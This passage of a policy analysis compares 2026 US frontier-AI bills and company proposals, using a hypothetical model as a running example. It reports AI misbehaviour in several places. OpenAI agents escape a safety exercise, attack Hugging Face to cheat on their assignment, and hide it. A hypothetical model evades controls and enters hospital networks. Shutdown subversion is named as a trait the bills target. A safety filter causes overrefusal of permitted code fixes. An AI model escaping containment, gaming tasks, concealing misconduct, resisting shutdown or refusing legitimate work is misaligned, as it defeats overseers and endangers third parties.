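The bill uses the common compute threshold of 10^26 calculations. The text before Congress contains a misprint that would set the threshold at 10 times 26, or 260 calculations, but a summary by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office gives the intended figure. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power would stay outside the law until Congress changed it.

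| Tier | Size test, over the past three years | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new model by release day; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Register with the government; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; report regularly on risks from internal use |
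| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

Affiliated companies count together, so a small laboratory owned by a large technology company could be in the top tier. Northmoor, which has spent $4 billion on AI, would be in the middle tier. A start-up that had spent billions but sold almost nothing would have only the duties of the bottom tier. It could still be fined for ignoring them, which does not seem possible under the New York and Illinois laws. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

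The bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same casualty and damage figures as California's. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Theft or extortion by a poorly supervised model would count if the losses were large enough.

Northmoor's safety framework would have to meet federal minimum requirements, which is an improvement on the state laws. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write the requirements. These could stop Northmoor from publishing an empty plan, but the bill leaves open whether they could also set a firm limit, such as a rule against releasing any model that can shut down hospitals.

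### Who would check the largest companies

The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework. An IVO would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. The bill defines that standard by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risks.

To get a licence, an IVO would have to send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

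The company being assessed would choose and hire its own IVO, and presumably pay it. The bill forbids payments that depend on the result of the yearly audit, but it has no such rule for IVOs and leaves their funding and conflicts of interest to later regulations. Sexton saw this weakness in private auditors generally, and the bill makes it worse by protecting IVOs from lawsuits. If an IVO carelessly approved a model that then caused 200 deaths, the families could not sue it for carelessness. They could sue only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would have to meet a higher standard of proof than in most civil cases.

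A careless IVO therefore mainly risks losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to put their warnings in writing.

At least every six months, an IVO would send its findings to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften them first. The company would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to do. The bill does not itself require the company to carry out the recommendations.

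All this would start slowly. Companies in the top tier would have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the first IVO with room for clients received its licence. The Under Secretary's office, which has to write all these rules, might also struggle. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the office. The only money the bill provides for it is fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

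### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of the company's testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI published its own account five days later.

California's law did not require OpenAI to report that its model had escaped from a test and attacked another company, because the law generally counts a loss of control only if somebody is hurt. FRONTIER lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident without defining it or requiring that anyone be hurt, and this incident seems a clear example. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it after having good reason to believe it had happened. The bill also covers stolen or altered model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt, and the same kind of deception by a model that the state laws cover.

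The first report would need only the date, the reason the incident qualified, whether it involved the company's internal use of the model, and anything else the Under Secretary required by regulation. If the company is in the top tier, as OpenAI almost certainly is, the Under Secretary could then order a special assessment by an IVO. The bill provides no similar way to investigate Northmoor.

In August, after the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was seeking to add language on containing models. He wanted a committee to meet in September to amend the bill and vote on it, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

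### Tamarack from training to an emergency order

If FRONTIER were law and all its duties were in force, Northmoor would have to register before it began training Tamarack, or pay $10,000 for each day it was late. It would have to tell the government who owns the company and whom to call, but no official would have to approve the training or the release.

Northmoor releases Tamarack through its own servers on 6 April and publishes its report on the model the same day, including the results of the hospital tests. The company can black out details that would help attackers, as long as it sends the Under Secretary a complete copy.

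On 27 April, Northmoor's engineers discover that Tamarack has evaded the company's controls and entered several hospital networks. Because patients could die, the company must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. It must send its report to the Under Secretary by 30 April.

On 1 May the Secretary of Commerce serves a provisional order suspending Tamarack. Normally the Secretary would first have to give Northmoor notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step by explaining in writing that the danger is too urgent to wait. The order must describe what created the risk, what Northmoor has to stop doing and what would get the order lifted. The Secretary could instead issue a narrower order that, for example, blocks only certain users or requires a particular safeguard.

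Northmoor has until 11 May to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the department has to show Northmoor the information it relied on and prove that the evidence supports the order. But the Secretary chooses the hearing officer, so this is not an independent appeal.

The provisional order lapses on 15 June at the latest. To keep Tamarack offline after that, the Secretary must replace it with a final order, based on a written finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A final order issued on 14 June would last until 12 September, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. Final orders must be published with sensitive details removed, and Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days.

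If Northmoor kept Tamarack running, it could be fined up to $10 million per violation, with each day again counted as a separate violation. Eighty days of maximum fines would equal its annual revenue. Anyone who wilfully broke the order, or directed others to break it, could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The order would also cover modified versions of Tamarack. It would cover later models trained largely on Tamarack's answers too, unless it exempted them. The order would bind anyone who knew about it and helped Northmoor evade it, but not a stranger acting alone with downloaded weights.

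### Six weeks before a judge can look

On 2 May, Northmoor could challenge the provisional order in court only by claiming that the law itself was unconstitutional. A court could not hear a challenge on any other grounds until the Secretary issued a final order, so Northmoor could lose about six weeks of sales before a judge examined the evidence. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, Northmoor could never bring that challenge.

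After a final order, Northmoor could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within 10 days. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The judge would decide whether the Secretary had acted reasonably and lawfully, but would not decide for themselves whether Tamarack was dangerous.

Fable was offline for less than three weeks in June. Under FRONTIER, an outage that short could have ended before Anthropic was able to put its evidence to a judge. The fastest formal remedy would have been to ask Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had issued the order, to lift it, and he would have had to answer within 14 days. But the bill would have helped Anthropic by requiring Lutnick to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, whereas the letter he sent did not explain the danger.

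To stop officials from going around this procedure, the bill also makes the emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model when an imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason. An administration could still use export controls if it said it was worried about Chinese spies. A company could challenge that explanation in court, but it would probably have to show that it was a pretext.

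The word "imminent" may also restrain officials less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. The Secretary might then be able to suspend Tamarack because it can attack hospitals, even if nobody had tried to use it that way. That reading would avoid the problem in SB 1047, under which the state could be unable to fine a company for a serious risk until the harm was close. It would also bring an emergency power much closer to a general power to block models. Courts might well reject such a broad reading of a section about emergencies, and Congress would do better to settle the question in the text.

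### The AI Kill Switch Act

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for proposing it. Their bill too would let companies release a model unless officials stepped in, but it would give the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security instead of the Commerce Department.

There are sensible arguments for either department. Commerce has CAISI, which has experience testing frontier models. Homeland Security includes the agency that helps hospitals and power companies defend against cyberattacks, so it might hear about an attack sooner and understand the damage better. But it would still need someone who could tell whether a particular model was responsible.

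The two bills would not fit together if Congress passed both as they stand. FRONTIER's July text would make the Commerce Secretary's order the only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to FRONTIER's emergency section. Without such a reference, a company that received an order from Homeland Security could argue that the department had no power to issue it, even while the company's model was attacking hospitals.

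### Nobody has to decide before release

In the Third Way memo, Sexton mainly criticizes FRONTIER for never requiring anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. The bill's text supports this criticism. Northmoor could publish its report when it releases Tamarack. An IVO would assess a larger rival at least every six months, but the rival could release a new model between assessments. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would only have to consider issuing an order.

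Northmoor has no IVO, so it may be that no outsider would examine the hospital results before 6 April. Its reports on internal risks could alert an official earlier, and the Secretary could then act before release, because the emergency power covers models in development. But an official who never read the reports and let the release go ahead would have broken only a general duty to review incoming reports.

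This gap matters most for open-weight models. A narrow amendment could fix much of this by requiring an official decision before a company publishes a frontier model's weights. That would be a form of licensing, but it would not affect most releases.

The sponsors have defended the bill mainly as a balance between safety and innovation. Obernolte said in a statement from his office that Congress had to keep up with AI "without undermining American innovation". Trahan stressed urgency, saying in a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases that Congress "needs to act before the next major incident". Neither statement explains why a model that has failed its developer's tests should go on sale before an official has looked at it.

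Technology companies have complained about the burden of frontier AI rules since SB 1047, and FRONTIER would place substantial duties on companies in its top tier. Each would have a yearly audit and at least two IVO assessments a year, and would have to respond to every IVO report. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, answered that it focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His description is fair for the top tier, which would probably contain about five companies, all of which could easily afford the audits. Northmoor would have a lighter burden, and the bill would not delay its release.

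Americans for Responsible Innovation had the opposite worry. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group objected that the bill would override state laws and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public can confidentially report safety incidents under the bill, so an employee could too, but nothing in it would stop the company from firing that employee. This omission is serious because the system depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal.

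### Trahan's November revision

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act of November 2026 would no longer override stronger state laws. It still relies on IVOs and gives the government power to block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

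Dropping the override met one of the main objections from safety groups, but it also weakened the sponsors' answer to the companies. In July the sponsors had promised one national standard instead of differing state rules. Under the revision, Northmoor would have federal duties on top of those in California, New York and Illinois, and a state could add stricter ones.

The original bill had made little progress by then. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. That month, LegiScan still listed FRONTIER as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

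## The Senate talks and the companies' own proposals

In September 2026 three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block the release of unsafe AI models. In return, the bill would override some state AI laws. The senators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The deal would give safety advocates a blocking power that no state law now provides, and companies a single set of rules for the risks the bill covered. The senators had not published a text, so the public relied on what aides and lobbyists told reporters.

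### What the bill would have done

Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that developers would have a "duty of care", meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The Secretary could also send government auditors to test the products.

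Northmoor might therefore have to show the Secretary why its filters were enough to stop people using Tamarack against hospitals. It would be hard to predict what would satisfy the Secretary, because reporters could not find out what the negotiators meant by "reasonable". SB 1047 used a similar standard but listed what a court should consider.

If the government blocked Tamarack, Northmoor could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were still discussing how much power officials would have, including who must go to court first. If officials can block a model without a judge's approval, Northmoor would lose sales while it sues, as Anthropic did in June. If officials must first persuade a judge, Northmoor could publish the weights before the judge rules. A short block that expires unless a judge extends it would limit the lost sales while giving the judge time to rule before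 the weights are published.

The bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. One aide gave the example of someone using AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon. The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois deal with that risk, so the bill would most obviously affect them. State laws on matters such as deepfakes would presumably stay in force.

### The dispute over testing

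According to Stan, the main fight was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks and biological or nuclear weapons.

The national laboratories know far more about weapons than an ordinary testing company, and much of that knowledge is classified. CAISI has more experience with frontier models. A sensible law would probably use both, but it would have to name one official to decide what the results mean.

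Cantwell was not part of the negotiations in mid-September, though she had commented on earlier drafts. She opposed a light-touch approach and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On 7 October she published her own framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. The bill would probably need Democratic votes to pass the Senate, so the negotiators could not easily ignore her.

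Another bill would have created an AI Safety Board and given reviewers access to a model 45 days before its release. Cruz objected to the bill on 29 September. The comparable period is 30 days in the June executive order and 90 days in Romney's 2024 bill. Early access would give reviewers time to find a problem, but it would protect the public only if someone could then delay the release or persuade the developer to delay it.

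### How the talks stalled

On 10 September, people close to the talks thought the senators might introduce their bill within a week. They said it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished draft. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) predicted a "rocky road".

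The talks were at a standstill by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement, so his committee could not vote on a bill until the "lame duck" session between the November elections and the new Congress. He had already cancelled a committee meeting on AI planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

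The senators apparently came close to a deal in late October. Disagreements with Anthropic then put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report summarised in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of the risks from its systems. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department "an ongoing injunction power", which apparently means a standing power to have models stopped. The senators do not appear to have introduced a bill by early December.

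Even a bill that passed might not have become law. President Trump said in September that the government already had enough power over AI companies, which Rozen took to mean that Trump would not sign new rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could "self-regulate". The June action against Anthropic somewhat supports Trump's argument, although the action relied on a disputed reading of export rules.

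### OpenAI's plan: compulsory tests but no veto

On 2 June OpenAI published its own proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A blueprint for a federal framework*. It called for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, add to them, and override state laws on the same risks. In September the company was lobbying Congress for compulsory national rules, LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

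The blueprint would require CAISI, once it had the staff and equipment, to evaluate the most capable models before their release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the plan line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and concluded that it was workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes. Publishing a warning does not stop a developer from releasing a model, and a lawsuit after a biological attack comes too late to undo the harm. Khan also noted that the plan never defines "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on that term.

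The blueprint would also have private assessors, certified by CAISI, examine developers periodically. Khan doubted this was necessary with only about five frontier developers. The government could examine so few companies itself, perhaps sooner, and would not depend on them for fees. That seems right for now, although the work would grow if each company kept releasing new versions.

### Anthropic's plan: a veto above a threshold of harm

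Anthropic proposed a different approach eight days after OpenAI. Its *Advanced AI Framework* called for tests like those the Federal Aviation Administration uses to approve aircraft, and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

By October the company was lobbying for a draft bill based on that framework. Under the bill, the government could block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, which relied on reporting by Politico. SB 53 and FRONTIER use essentially the same figures. In effect, only the Commerce Department could stop a model.

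A threshold like this would keep officials from blocking a model because it gave bad financial advice or embarrassed the president. But almost any powerful model carries some tiny risk of a billion-dollar loss, so a workable law has to specify how likely the harm must be as well as how large. It would be hard to defend blocking Tamarack over a one-in-a-million chance of enabling such an attack, or releasing it if the chance were one in ten.

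An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence. This condition has the right aim but does not remove the conflict of interest that Sexton saw in private auditors. Khan suggests the usual remedies of rotating auditors and having someone other than the company choose them.

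Anthropic proposed a federal veto, then resisted an injunction power for the same department. The two positions are consistent if it wanted officials to act only on the result of a test, not whenever they chose. After its experience in June, the company had an obvious reason to care about that difference.

### Amodei's November proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. Under it, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

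Like SB 1047's ban, the waiting period would cover a company's own use of its model. Northmoor could not use Tamarack to design a successor until the evaluators inside the company had time to study Tamarack.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Gary Marcus had warned of this at the 2023 Senate hearing. Khan made a similar point about OpenAI's blueprint, comparing its audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a serious competitor. Whether the requirements are fair depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for the tests.

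But the charge is weak as a description of Amodei's whole plan. The waiting period would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would be unlikely to ask for government power over its own training runs.

Regulatory capture is more likely to happen through details such as how the tests are designed. OpenAI wanted CAISI to work with the companies to develop its tests of whether AI is speeding up its own development, using measurements that the companies supply. Khan warned that a neutral law built on the industry's own tests would in effect be an industry regime. The government needs the companies' expertise, but it can publish the test methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final decision for itself.

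### When the reviewer misses its deadline

OpenAI proposed that a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI did not finish its pre-release review on time, even if the delay was due to CAISI's lack of staff or computers.

Suppose Northmoor submits Tamarack on 1 March under a law that allows 60 days for the review. CAISI is busy with three other models and has not finished the hospital tests by 30 April. Northmoor could release Tamarack that day under OpenAI's rule, but would have to wait until the tests were finished under a strict licensing rule.

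The argument for automatic release is that an agency should not be able to keep a product off the market by doing nothing. Otherwise, an administration that disliked Northmoor could block its model by never ruling on it. But as Khan points out, automatic release protects the public least when the agency is most overloaded. Congress could weaken the law without repealing it by cutting CAISI's budget. A developer could also submit a model during a busy month, or hand over documents slowly, so that the deadline passes before the agency finishes its review.

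In OpenAI's plan, a missed deadline does limited damage. The public would lose a warning, but CAISI could not have blocked Tamarack. If the reviewer has a veto, as in Anthropic's plan, automatic release could allow the sale of a model that the reviewer was about to reject.

Khan suggests giving the agency enough money for the work or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. An extension is a reasonable compromise for a model that stays on the company's own servers, especially if the time limit is paused whenever the developer is late with documents. If the reviewer later found a serious problem, officials with an emergency power could still take the model offline. They could not do that with published weights, so a developer that wants to publish them should have to wait until the review is finished.

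### One national rule or stronger state laws

Congress had tried to override state AI laws before. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on them as part of Trump's budget bill. Cruz's Senate version tied the moratorium to broadband money, and Cantwell complained that this held the funding "hostage" (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then worked out a five-year version with exceptions for areas such as children's online safety. Blackburn backed out, Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, supporters failed to get preemption into the annual defence bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* noted that neither attempt included a meaningful federal standard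 to replace the state laws.

The 2026 Senate talks offered defenders of state laws a better deal, since the federal government would at least gain the power to block dangerous models. Industry groups have mostly cited cost in arguing for national rules. An economist at one trade association, the CCIA, told S&P Global (2025) that overriding discriminatory state rules would lower the government's purchasing costs and raise economic growth. That argument is not very persuasive for frontier safety laws, because the three states' laws are similar and their main duties fall on only a few rich companies.

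The security argument is better. California cannot use the federal government's classified information about weapons and hostile countries to test a model. A model on the internet also reaches users in every state, so it makes little sense for one state to treat it as safe and another as a possible weapon.

Opponents of preemption worry that Congress would lock in weak rules. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft of the Great American AI Act would turn today's minimum protections into "a federal ceiling", Roll Call reported. States have passed laws while Congress has debated. If the federal government overrode those laws and then declined to use its new power, states could not step in. This was a realistic worry in September 2026, when the president was calling the danger a hoax.

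The override could also take effect too early. SB 53 is already in force, while the federal tests that would replace it may take years to develop. Khan mentions a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. If Congress overrode state law as soon as the federal law took effect, Northmoor might release Tamarack when neither California nor the federal government could enforce a safety rule against it.

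Congress could avoid that gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests were running. It could also let state attorneys general enforce the federal standard, as Trahan's office said the June draft would do. Companies would then follow one set of rules, and states could still sue them if federal officials did nothing.

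## The SAFE, MONITOR and superintelligence bills: approval before release, or prohibition

While the Senate talks were stalled, other members of Congress wrote stricter bills. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A day earlier, three House members published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, short for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations, which would place government testers inside AI companies. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from September, would forbid anyone to build superintelligence.

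| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) |
| Who would examine models | Independent verification organizations (IVOs) | Government evaluators inside the companies | A new cabinet-level agency |
| Main rule | No release without approval | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence; other advanced development pauses until rules exist |

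### The MONITOR Act's licence

In their comparison of the bills for the newsletter Transformer, Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as a "full-on licensing regime". A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the evaluations. For Tamarack, the process would run roughly like this:

1. Northmoor seeks approval to release the model.
2. An IVO, a private auditor of the kind FRONTIER would also use, checks it.
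3. Northmoor may release Tamarack once it has approval. The government can block the model if it is dangerous.

Until then Tamarack stays off the market, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

Hashim and colleagues do not give MONITOR's time limit for a decision or its penalty for releasing a model without approval. Without a deadline, Northmoor could wait indefinitely for a decision. If the penalty were a flat $1 million a day, as in the earlier federal testing bills, the richest companies could afford to release models without a licence.

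The licence would also put more pressure on the auditors. An IVO that works slowly or asks hard questions would delay sales, so a developer would have a stronger reason to look for a lenient one. If developers choose their own IVOs, as they would under FRONTIER, this could undo much of the benefit of requiring approval. The regulator could avoid the problem by assigning an IVO to each model.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had explained in September why he wanted a law. He wrote that Congress had left social media companies to regulate themselves and had failed, and that researchers were now losing control of AI agents. He thought one of the most promising ideas was to put independent monitors inside AI companies, and he wanted every company to be required to have them.

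Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They are right about the delay before release, since OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 until officials were satisfied. But a statute would also have to define which models need approval, and the White House would not publish a definition over the summer.

### Government testers inside the companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs of California, Don Beyer of Virginia and Celeste Maloy of Utah first released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, proposed compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and "civil penalties for violations", but gave no amounts for the penalties. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said companies should be able to show "they've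 done their homework" before their systems are widely used.

The draft goes further than that remark suggests, because it would require testing before a company used a model internally. If Northmoor's engineers wanted to use Tamarack to write the company's own software, government evaluators working at Northmoor would test the model first, and again before customers got access. SB 1047 also covered internal use, but it left the testing to the developer, with a yearly check by an outside auditor.

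Embedded evaluators could learn how Tamarack works while Northmoor was still training it, and notice if the company changed a test after a bad result. Northmoor might also not need to send its weights to a government computer, a requirement that was one of the weaknesses of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. But evaluators who spend years beside the same engineers might start to share their optimism, or hope to be hired by them. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though each new team would need time to learn the systems.

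Testing before internal use might still come too late for some accidents, because they can happen during the tests. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped during a safety exercise and attacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. An on-site evaluator could have prevented the break-in only by checking how well OpenAI had sealed off the exercise.

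SAFE would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. This is a large change from the state laws, which let Northmoor write its own limits. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A separate emergency power would let officials stop a model that posed what Jacobs called a "serious and immediate danger".

Having both powers avoids a problem in the earlier bills. Tamarack's ability to attack hospitals might be unacceptable even if no attack was expected soon. The Secretary could then refuse the release without stretching "imminent" to cover a danger that might take years to appear. The draft would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause to third parties.

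### Limits on how fast AI improves

The most unusual part of the SAFE draft would let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how quickly its models become more capable, or on the resources it uses to build them, such as computing power. CAISI could also make the company "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

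A limit on inputs would be easier to check. CAISI might let Northmoor at most triple its training computation each year, so Tamarack's successor could use no more than 9 × 10^26 calculations. Inspectors could check compliance by comparing the chips, the electricity and the training records. But Northmoor's engineers might use a better training method to get a far more capable model from the same computation, which the limit would not prevent.

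A limit on capabilities addresses the danger more directly but is harder to follow. Northmoor cannot know exactly how good a model will be at hacking until it has trained it. The company would need to pause training at intervals to test the model, and halt if the scores rose too quickly. Somebody would also have to decide which scores count, because a model could improve slowly at mathematics and very quickly at deceiving its supervisors.

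The clause has companies set the limits they must obey, so a lot would depend on whether CAISI could reject lenient ones. If it could not, the limits might be as weak as some of the promises companies can make under SB 53.

Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. That description is fair if dealing with the pace means slowing development, since the superintelligence bill would stop it. SAFE could let Northmoor keep improving its models while its evaluators caught up.

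The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after the bill became law, but most other measures would take effect 18 months later. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, for example, most of it would take effect on 1 September 2028. Northmoor could release a new model in the summer of 2028 without meeting the federal standards, and until September officials could use only the emergency power against it.

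### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September and published it on 23 September. Barrett (2026) reported that day, in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, that it would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar complained that the average food truck faces more regulation than the most advanced AI.

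Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, define superintelligence in two ways. Either would be enough for the ban to apply:

- The system's abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it so that they did.
- The system is capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

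Nobody could develop or deploy such a system. The new department would supervise the destruction of any that already existed. Northmoor could not get a licence for one by showing it had good safeguards, because the bill treats the system itself as the danger.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the department was running and had made rules for reviewing models. The department would then monitor frontier models from training onwards for dangerous precursor traits. The sponsors give subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks as examples, and the department would supervise the removal of such abilities.

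A person who tried to break or get round the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a business or revoking its right to operate. FRONTIER's prison term for defying an emergency order is half as long, and no other bill discussed here would close a company down.

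An American ban would not stop a laboratory abroad, so the sponsors would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence anywhere in the world. A licence has the same limitation, because requiring Northmoor to wait does not stop people from downloading a model that a Chinese company has published. But a permanent ban would have worse consequences if other countries refused to join, because the United States would have given up the technology without preventing anyone else from building it.

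### Whether the ban would cover today's models

The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would outlaw existing systems. The first definition largely supports this. It does not specify whether a model must match an average adult or the best expert in each field, and "a broad range" of tasks need not be most of them. The leading models of late 2026 write software, translate, solve advanced mathematics and find security flaws at least as well as most people, and sometimes better than specialists. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that this is a broad range.

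Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill used a similar definition, based on matching or exceeding people at most tasks. The loose wording mattered less there because the bill's compulsory testing and daily fines applied to models above a compute threshold, whether or not they met the definition. Such wording is much too loose for a crime that carries 20 years in prison, because an engineer at Northmoor needs to know in advance whether their work is legal.

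The second definition is narrower. Helping a gang disable a hospital falls far short of overthrowing a government, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the systems of 2025 could not cause a serious loss of control. But "undermining" is a broader word. A model that writes persuasive false stories about an election might undermine the government in the ordinary sense, though the sponsors seem to mean something much bigger.

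Existing models could also have the precursor traits. OpenAI's agents have already carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. If the rule covers every model able to carry one out, it would be hard for any good programming model to pass, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether or not the computer's owner has agreed to the search. Removing that skill would probably also make the model worse at repairing software. In June, even a filter meant to block one hacking technique made Fable refuse some requests to fix insecure code.

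It is less clear whether the bill would make anyone a criminal for having built such a model. Sanders's office said the bill would outlaw systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. The sponsors' summary describes a milder process, in which the department oversees the ability's removal. On that reading, Northmoor could repair Tamarack under supervision, and its staff would risk prison only if they evaded the process. Ordinary chatbot users seem safe on either reading, because the ban covers developing and deploying a system, but a hospital that installed one for its staff might not be.

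So Reason is right about the definition, but "criminalize today's AI" probably overstates what the sponsors intend. They could fix much of the problem by limiting the ban to systems that outperform the best human experts at nearly all mental work. But a company might then discover it had broken the law only after building the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. A wide definition leaves a margin of safety, which may be why the sponsors included systems that someone could easily modify. They could instead create that margin with the pause and the testing, and reserve prison sentences for a crime that people can recognise.

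### Casar's narrower ban on AI that builds AI

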